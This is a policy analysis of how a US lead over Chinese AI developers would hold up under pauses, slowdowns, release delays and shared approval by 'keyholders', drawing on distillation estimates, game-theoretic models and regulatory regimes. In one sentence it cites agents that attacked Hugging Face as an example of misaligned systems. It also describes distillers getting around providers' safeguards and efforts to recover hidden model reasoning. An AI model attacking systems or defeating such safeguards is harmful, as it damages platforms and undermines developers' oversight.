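Diffusion is progress that a follower gains from the leader's work, for example through published ideas, theft or cheaper data. People argue most about distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

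The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how far behind China would be if it did not copy American models through distillation. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The institute used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

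80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation's 6.5-month benefit to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with the other figure. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and four times the compute is worth 6.5. By the same arithmetic, American developers that gave up half of their research compute would lose about 3.25 months of lead, not half of it.

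Subtracting 6.5 from 13 also gives almost exactly the lag Epoch AI observed. This is mildly reassuring, but other mixtures of compute, talent and copying could produce the same lag. The direct evidence about distillation is thin. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. A weak model can therefore learn a lot from a strong one, but a model already close to the frontier has less to learn.

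Chinese developers evidently think distillation is worth a lot of effort. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) points out that the gains can also spread, because other Chinese developers can distil from the first one to succeed.

But the volume of distillation is a poor guide to its benefit. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of an earlier set of campaigns that Anthropic had detected to be very mixed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that training on a stronger model's answers doesn't always improve a model, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

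ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Months later, the sellers often offer the same material to others far more cheaply, so a laboratory that waits can get similar results for less.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

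A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time this gives a leader that stops. The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research, and diffusion closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is therefore *a* + *dG*.

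If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the quantity G + a/d shrinks by the same proportion every month:

G + a/d = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt)

The follower draws level when G = 0. Dividing both sides by a/d then gives 1 = (1 + dG₀/a)e^(−dT), so the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/d

where u = dG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

The gap is easiest to measure in months of the leader's normal progress. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace then advances one unit a month. If u = 3.9, about 0.8 of that unit comes from diffusion and 0.2 from the follower's own research, so d = 0.8/6, or about 13% of the gap each month. The time to close the gap is therefore T = ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months. The gap falls from 6 units to 3.5 after three months of delay, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. A follower that kept the same pace entirely through its own research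 would close the gap in six months.

AI Futures Project proposed both the lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and Gan chose the value of u that fits them, so the 12 months is an input to Gan's calculation rather than a finding. Nobody has directly measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catch-up still takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of that progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

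The Institute for Progress figures suggest a similar answer. If China's own compute would keep it 13 months behind the United States, then without distillation it would catch up 13 months after American models stopped improving. Distillation might let it catch up sooner, perhaps after 6.5 months if copying worked equally well to the end, but wouldn't take it past the American models. So a year is a plausible estimate of how long the United States could stop before China overtook it, but is at the high end for how long China would take to draw level.

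### A leader that slows down

The developer in the earlier example stops work for one month in every five, so it advances at 0.8 of its normal speed and loses 0.2 months of progress each month. If this happened to every American developer and nothing else changed, a seven-month lead would last 7/0.2 = 35 months. If half of the work continued during each approval, a cycle would take 4.5 months instead of five, so the loss would fall to 0.5/4.5 = 0.11 months each month and the lead would last 63 months. A rule that delayed only releases, while all research continued, would not use up the lead in this way.

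Diffusion makes the lead last longer. If the leader continues at speed v and the follower's own research proceeds at speed a, the gap moves towards (v − a)/d, at which point both progress at the same speed. The follower never overtakes if v is at least a, but otherwise it eventually does unless the leader finishes first.

The table applies these formulas to a follower that starts seven months behind and keeps pace until the leader stops or slows down.

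| Share of follower's progress from own research | Time to catch a leader that stops | If the leader slows to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 months | Gap settles at 5.3 months of normal progress |
| 50% | 10 months | Gap settles at 4.2 months of normal progress |
| 80% | 8 months | Gap keeps shrinking but never closes |
| 90% | 7 months | Follower draws level after 49 months |
| 100% | 7 months | Follower draws level after 35 months |

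With the 20% share that Gan's scenario implies, the leader could slow to a fifth of its normal speed without being overtaken. At 80% speed, it would need 6.6 months to cover the remaining gap of 5.3 units, so its lead in calendar time would hardly have changed. But it would have less room for a further delay, because if the leader stopped, the follower could now catch up in 12 months instead of 14.

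Gan also has a fuller model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up AI research. In this model, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability. The leader can cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% and stay ahead. If the leader cuts it to 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

These results assume that the follower's own research is slow. The Institute for Progress estimate could also mean that Chinese research, without copying, would advance as fast as American research but start 13 months behind. In that case, a leader slowed to 80% speed would be overtaken after 13/0.2 = 65 months. Diffusion would then make the lead last nearly twice as long, but not permanently. Either way, a delay of this size would take years to use up the lead, so a government would have time to notice the trend and change the rule.

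### Withholding a model or developing it more slowly

A six-month delay in releasing models would affect a national lead very differently from a six-month stop in development. If American laboratories kept developing models but released each one six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to copy. The more they rely on those releases, the more the delay would hold them back.

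If Chinese developers lost the full six months, American public models would still be seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and unreleased American models would be 13 months ahead. If they lost three months, those leads would be four and ten months. If they lost nothing, the public lead would shrink to one month, but the unreleased models would still be seven months ahead.

Now suppose the laboratories stopped development for six months instead. With the same seven-month lead and a follower that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, the gap would fall to 2.7 months. Six months after they restarted, it would have widened again to 4.8 months, because the leader at full speed would advance faster than a follower with little left to copy. A release delay is therefore much safer for a government whose main concern is staying ahead.

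A realistic approval delay is also much shorter than six months. A 20-business-day review, for example, would add about three weeks. Even if the review did not slow Chinese developers at all, the delay would use up only a tenth of a seven-month public lead, and it would do so once, not at every release.

Withholding a model does not keep everything about it secret. Epoch AI describes how ideas spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs and attempts to reconstruct a breakthrough from public information. Just knowing that something is possible can help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. A company that withheld a model but announced its results would still give its rivals some of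 this help.

Gan's model can't be used to test the benefit of withholding releases, because diffusion in it depends on the leader's best AI system, even if no one outside the company can use it. That assumption would be right if most diffusion came from theft or leaked research, but wrong if most came from querying public systems.

If only release is delayed, the developer can use a finished model to help build its successor while the keyholders are still examining it. This protects the lead but does not reduce the dangers of internal use. ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. A release delay also keeps much of the national lead inside a few companies. Until the model is released, hospitals and factories can't benefit from it, and the armed forces can only if the government arranges early access.

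### When there is less to copy

American developers are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that a customer is harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its measures cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90–99%. OpenAI said its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

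If these measures last, China will probably fall further behind, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months. Similarly, in Gan's fuller model, halving diffusion raises the time needed to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to about 15.

But the measures weaken the argument for delaying releases. If Chinese developers can no longer learn much from a model after its release, they lose little when the release comes late, and each month of waiting reduces the public lead by nearly a month. The United States can't count the full benefit of stopping distillation and also assume that late releases would slow China by depriving it of models to distil. Some distillation and other forms of diffusion would remain, though.

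Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning does even less to protect its programming ability from being copied, because customers can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and can check whether the finished code works.

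Chinese developers also make their own discoveries. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, including DeepSeek's method of reducing the memory a model needs. ChinaTalk doubts that this research makes up for their shortage of compute, because American laboratories can also adopt published methods and have the chips to try many more ideas.

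Qian considers several other supposed Chinese advantages and finds none likely to change the frontier during a temporary slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. These are good reasons to doubt a Chinese surge within a few months, but weaker reasons to doubt one over several years.

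The follower can change its strategy, which is a more serious problem for the favourable calculations. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. The Information instead reported that the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House.

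A rule that looked safe because China depended on American models could gradually reduce that dependence. If American progress slowed, other Chinese companies would have less to copy and more reason to do as ByteDance did. Their own research might then supply half of their progress instead of a fifth, in which case the follower in the table would catch a stopped leader in 10 months instead of 14.

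### Slowing down at the wrong time

A leader can stay ahead and still make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's fuller model, the takeoff is like the one in the earlier contest between three developers. The follower starts six months behind, races throughout, and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Either country's AI can cause a global catastrophe.

The results depend on what happens when the first country finishes. In Gan's main case, the danger from both countries ends at that point, perhaps because the first country uses its AI to protect everyone. In the other case, each country's development remains dangerous until that country finishes.

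| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Stops for 12 months, with the compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
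| Stops for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the restriction to older models both make the leader's own development safer. Without a follower, the ceiling would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the restriction would reduce it to 68%. When there is a follower, both raise the total risk in Gan's main case because they slow the leader most towards the end, when AI is most capable. The follower then draws close with an equally powerful but less safe system. Its contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the restriction.

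Keyholders might have effects similar to those of both rules. If they became stricter as models became more dangerous, they would act much like the ceiling. If they had to approve each model before its developer could use it for research, the developer would have to keep working with an older one until they did. A delay of a few weeks would have a smaller effect than the lag of months that Gan considers, but in the same direction.

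The foreign follower also limits how much a common domestic rule can achieve. The best common rule in the earlier contest nearly stopped capability research, but a racing foreign follower would overtake developers bound by it after about 14 months. If those developers must stay ahead while keeping their usual safety research, the best constant share of compute for capability research is about 2.5%, and the risk is 57% instead of 6%.

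These results favour slowing down early and using the time for safety research. They give much weaker support to the claim that a domestic rule can backfire, because that claim depends on the danger ending once the first country finishes. If both countries must finish, the ceiling leaves the risk at about 99%, the same as in a full-speed race, and using older models reduces it slightly. Gan calls all of these probabilities illustrative, and they also assume the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does.

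## Whether rivals slow down when one developer does

Most of the calculations so far assume that rivals keep going when one developer waits. In Gan's contest between three developers, the other two can respond, but they slow down far less than the one that restrains itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more willing in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 paper *Racing to Ruin*). According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said that it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same.

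Even with promises like these, companies might never slow down, because each can wait for another to start. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The pauses of summer 2026 also don't show whether rivals slow down when one developer does, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents of their own.

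Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University have built two models of when a rival would follow a developer that slows down. Firms can pause and resume in one model, but in the other a firm that stops can never start again.

### Firms that can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

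In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In "pacing", firms that are level move along the threshold together at speed g. If one is ahead, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader slows down to let it catch up, provided the lead is small enough to be worth giving up. So when a leader slows down, even a cooperative rival keeps racing until the lead is gone.

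Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give a full race the same value to the firms as the actual, changing rate does.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two boundaries | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, a firm gains by racing even if its rival would pace forever. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. At intermediate hazard levels, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, although both would earn more by pacing.

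Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the region's boundaries of 0.5 and 1. A leader slightly ahead of its rival gets a payoff of 0.345 (per unit of its current profit) if both race. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. By the same formulas, it would get 0.370 if the rival started pacing once they were level. Slowing down therefore risks a loss of 1.5% for a possible gain of 7%, and is worth trying if the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. But if the lead were three times as large, the leader would do better to race even against a rival certain to reciprocate.

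Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. The model assumes both firms know how great the danger is, which is a serious limitation. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is low will race even if its rival correctly thinks otherwise.

In the middle region, the firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as both have done so, and races forever once either stops. The threat works less well if capability is hidden. A firm whose models become visible only on release can race in secret between development and release, building a lead before its rival responds.

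The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.6, the limit is 13% of the time that profits take to double in a full race. With a hazard of 0.9, it is 88%, and above the upper boundary pacing can survive any lag. If profits doubled in a year, the two limits would be about six and a half weeks and ten and a half months. These figures are only illustrative, since they imply very impatient firms, which value profit a year away at an eighth of profit today.

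### Firms that stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each advancing at the same speed until it stops. The danger lasts until both have stopped. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also risks disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the risk outweighs the gain for two equally advanced firms. Neither has to threaten the other, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

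If the rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, it keeps gaining on that firm in the meantime, and the danger continues. With a long enough lag, neither firm is willing to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In an example with a hazard of 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a discount rate of 10%, all per year, this can happen only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice a stop. With a shorter lag, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat too far before stopping.

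Trust matters more in this example. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be facing a rival that will never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is not of this kind, and there are three zones. When trust is low, nobody stops and disaster is certain. At a medium level, firms that are willing to stop may do so together, but may also race forever. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first, so two willing firms are less and less likely to race forever as trust rises. These are the boundaries for the same example, worked out from the paper's formulas:

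| Average time to notice a stop | Nobody stops if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The medium zone shrinks as detection gets faster and is gone by the time the detection lag falls to a year. Faster detection at first makes it harder for the firms to stop together, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. With a four-year lag, waiting is too dangerous to be tempting. At a trust level of 8.3%, shortening the lag from four years to two rules out a joint stop, and stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the lag falls below about seven months.

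Developers usually learn about a rival's new model within months, so faster detection would probably help. The low levels of trust in the table are less reassuring, because they depend on a hazard so high that a year of racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. With a hazard of 0.6, the boundary for a six-month lag rises from 7.9% to 19%.

The result also depends on the assumption that stopping makes everyone safe. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger persisted after both firms had stopped, they would have a reason to stop only if it were growing, however severe it was.

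### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when speed and caution conflict. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

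From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

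In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. Participants still chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the other two.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. This is some evidence that caution by one competitor encourages caution in another, but a cautious reply is far from certain.

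The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.11). When both players had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

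Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory. Both hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. Players took as many risks in the 90% group as in the 60% group, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The planned regression also allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others. For players who had just chosen Safe, it reduces the effect of an Unsafe move by the rival from 1.9 times the odds to 1.3 times, and this smaller effect was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

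The game also differs from the AI race in relevant ways. A setback hurt only the winner, so players had no shared disaster to avoid. Unlike real developers, they could see each other's moves after every round but could not talk, make promises or pause.

### Keyholders as witnesses

Neither the models nor the experiment included keyholders, so any conclusion from them about shared approval is an inference. The most promising inference is that keyholders could convince rivals that a pause is real.

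Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wants laboratories to be able to check that rivals have stopped or slowed, and that nobody is using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. If a developer needs a keyholder's consent to restart training, the keyholder must have enough access to know whether the developer is already training. The keyholder could tell rivals this without revealing anything else about the model.

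Outside evaluators are beginning to get this access, but they have no power to withhold consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements from November 2026 under which METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and another evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA.

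*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators like METR could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a hidden advance. If a company normally uses a new model internally for three months before release, weekly reports from an evaluator could cut the lag from three months to about a week. That would make pacing possible in the example with a hazard of 0.6, where pacing can work with a lag of up to six and a half weeks.

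However, an evaluator watching a company's largest training run may know nothing about another run in a rented data centre, and inspection between states is even harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check for forbidden research, including whistleblowers and reviews of training code, some of which are not ready for use.

Better witnesses would also make it easier for each company to wait for proof that the other had stopped. A keyholder that served both companies could avoid this by getting each to promise to stop and having both promises take effect on the same day, so that neither had to go first.

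### Restarting as a threat

If a developer has paused and needs several parties' approval to restart, it can't respond quickly when a rival breaks a promise to slow down. The rival's head start lasts until the developer resumes work, so the time spent getting approval adds to the time it takes to notice the breach.

Suppose that without keyholders a company would discover a rival's breach after three months and respond immediately. With weekly reports and three keyholders who take 9.2 days to approve a restart, as in the earlier example, the rival's head start would be about 16 days. But if one keyholder took two months, the head start would be almost ten weeks, which would erase most of the benefit of early detection. Under a unanimous rule, one keyholder might also block the restart entirely.

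A rival might even count on the keyholders to refuse, since their job is to prevent dangerous training and they may be least willing to allow it when two companies are about to race. The problem could be worse between countries. Gan argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to another's secret advance, and waiting for permission would use up some of that time.

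On the other hand, if a pause is hard to end, a rival can be more confident that it will last. Pauses do last in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop without needing a threat. Giving keyholders power over a restart might also increase a rival's trust by persuading it that the developer is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could support an earlier stop, but could also prolong a race that permanent stops would have ended.

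Whether a slow restart does harm therefore depends on how dangerous the race is. If the danger is great enough, firms have their own reasons to hold back, so a developer doesn't need to be able to retaliate quickly. If the danger is small, rivals will race whatever the restart rule is. In between, rivals hold back only if they expect retaliation, so a slow restart could make it worthwhile for them to defect.

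### A clause that frees the developer

The approval rule could include a release clause that lets the developer restart without further consent if a rival pulls ahead. This would restore the threat and limit how much the developer could lose by accepting the rule. None of the models includes such a clause, but they suggest some problems with writing one.

A rival's lead of a specified size, or proof that the rival had broken its own promise, would be a better trigger for the clause than the rival catching up. In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it is level, so a leader that resumed development as soon as its lead began to shrink would never give the rival a chance to slow down in return. Even a clause that applied only when the rival took the lead might end most pauses early, because the lead has tended to change hands every few weeks.

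The developer also has an incentive to exaggerate its rival's progress, because it gains from restarting whether or not the rival is ahead. It can do this without lying. An American developer, for example, could have cited the Chinese model Kimi K3's win at front-end coding without mentioning that the model was well behind in cyber abilities. Exaggeration is hardest to disprove when the rival is secretive.

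If the developer's word were enough, it could escape the rule whenever it wished, but requiring the keyholders to confirm every claim would bring back the delay. A compromise would be to agree in advance which tests count and give the keyholders ten days to reject a claim, after which it would be accepted. Even then, if the keyholders wrongly accepted one false claim in ten, a developer that made a false claim every month would have a 47% chance of escaping the rule within six months. Limiting the number of claims, or imposing a longer wait after each rejected one, would reduce that chance.

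A mistake could also spread from one developer to another. If two paused developers both had release clauses and one restarted on a false claim, the other could then truthfully invoke its own clause, because its rival had in fact restarted.

A release clause could lift only some restrictions, letting the developer train until it caught up with its rival but still requiring the keyholders' approval to release the model. This would be a weaker threat than an unlimited race, but the approval requirement would still be useful, because a rival's lead doesn't make the developer's own model safer.

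## One approval rule for every developer in a market

A developer needs a release clause only if its rivals can get ahead while it waits. A government can prevent this among companies that sell in the same market by making all of them wait. Every model comes out later, but the order of release stays the same. In Gan's contest between three developers, a common rule also reduced the risk of catastrophe more than three times as much as one developer's restraint did.

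### Equal delays

Under a common rule, a developer loses ground only if it waits longer than its rivals. In the earlier example, two developers release the best model in turn, seven weeks apart. If both wait three weeks for approval, each still leads half the time. If reviewers spend one week on one developer's models and four weeks on the other's, the second developer leads only 29% of the time, the same as if it alone had faced a three-week delay.

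Chance can produce such differences even when the reviewers are impartial. Suppose two developers submit comparable models a week apart, and each needs answers from three reviewers who take 5 days on average, as before. About 17% of the time, the second developer has all its answers before the first does. A fixed waiting period would remove this variation, but simple cases would then take as long as hard ones.

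Treating developers equally is harder if the rule stops their work. A developer that gains one unit of capability every two months advances as fast as one that gains two units every four months. If both must stop for a month after each model, the first gains one unit every three months (0.33 a month) and the second gains two every five (0.40 a month). The rule puts the first developer behind, although both wait equally long each time. That developer would probably respond by making fewer, larger advances, which are harder to review.

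The rule must also cover every company that competes for the same customers. If a government makes approval a condition of selling in its market, foreign developers have to comply there too. An American rule would stop a Chinese company from winning American customers while an American rival waited for approval, but the Chinese company could still win customers in Brazil and train its next model at home.

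### Who needs consent

Of the main regimes in place or in preparation in December 2026, only China's clearly requires an outside party's consent before release.

| Regime | Consent before release? | Who can block or withdraw a model | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration of generative AI | Yes, for public services | The internet regulator | Anyone serving the public in mainland China |
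| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | No | The European Commission, after release | Anyone supplying the EU |
| California's and New York's safety laws | No | Nobody in advance | Developers with large revenues |
| White House vetting plan | Officially no | Officially nobody | Volunteers with closed models |
| White House accord | No | Nobody | Six signatories |

Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a public chatbot. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* (2025) reports that each company at one point had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers.

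The Chinese government then relaxed the process because it was afraid of falling behind. Technology executives lobbied for simpler rules, and regulators let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data. In one month in the spring of 2024, ten government agencies called one leading company to urge progress on Chinese models. This partly supports the objection to shared approval, since it shows that competition can weaken an approval rule even in a country whose leaders care a lot about control.

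However, Chinese developers were catching up while they still needed approval. DeepSeek, a start-up funded largely by its founder's hedge fund, nearly matched OpenAI's best model in early 2025. The state was also easing the rules, subsidising computing power and building public data sets at the time, so nobody can tell from this record how much faster China would have progressed without registration.

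The length of the wait matters more to a developer than the number of questions. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese developers tend to release models soon after finishing them, which suggests that registration is now quick for established companies or that they do much of it before the model is ready. It could also mean that some releases fall outside the regime.

Registration covers services for the public, not research or internal use. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model and use it to build the next one without asking the regulator. The Wall Street Journal traces the rules to the leadership's wish to control information, and a model that avoids forbidden political subjects may still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules constrain Chinese developers when they sell chatbots at home but do little to hold back their research. They would be a rough counterpart to an American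 rule on releases, but not to one on training.

The European Union makes access to its market conditional on following its AI Act, which applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Nobody has to approve the model first, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. If breaking a rule gained the company $400 million, a 20% chance of that fine would cancel the gain on average. A developer could launch elsewhere first, but it would give up its European sales until it complied.

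American states require less. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. According to Lawfare, some provisions of the California and New York laws apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These laws can impose the same duties on large developers without making any of them wait for approval.

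### The White House plan

The federal review is voluntary, but it could cause more delay than the state laws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that President Trump's June order caps the review at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A classified test determines which models qualify. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

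According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a partisan account that relies on Axios' unnamed sources, the framework limits how a company's own employees may use a new model during the 30 days. If that is right, the review slows research as well as sales, which would matter a great deal in a race. Research would not stop completely, because staff could carry on with older models.

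It is also unclear how voluntary the plan is. Hess (2026) already raised this question in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating that month which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that fears losing government contracts or being ordered to switch off its best model may feel it has to volunteer.

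This kind of pressure might not fall equally on every developer. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict when the order appeared. If officials reviewed a favoured company's models in a week and took the full month to review a critic's, the rule would change which company led even though it applied to both.

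The voluntary accord of 29 September provides for outside auditors but no waiting period. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, which would be closer to a common institution. Siegler notes that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. The body would be a keyholder only if developers had to pass its tests before release.

A federal regime would first have to define what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a proposal from OpenAI covers overriding state laws in far more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. Without agreed thresholds and methods, two companies with equally dangerous models could get very different reviews. Congress may return to the subject soon, since Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

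### Amodei's plan and the evaluator pledges

Dario Amodei wants a common rule but has tried to begin without one. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned systems might do. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

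Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the main attraction of a common rule.

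Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would set it back only a little if rivals refused to copy it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any particular policy.

The pledge is also narrower than it first sounded. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, which examines biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval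 to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who are still not keyholders. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the additional legal requirements that Amodei proposed on 30 November, which would apply only to frontier companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test their models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend that period.

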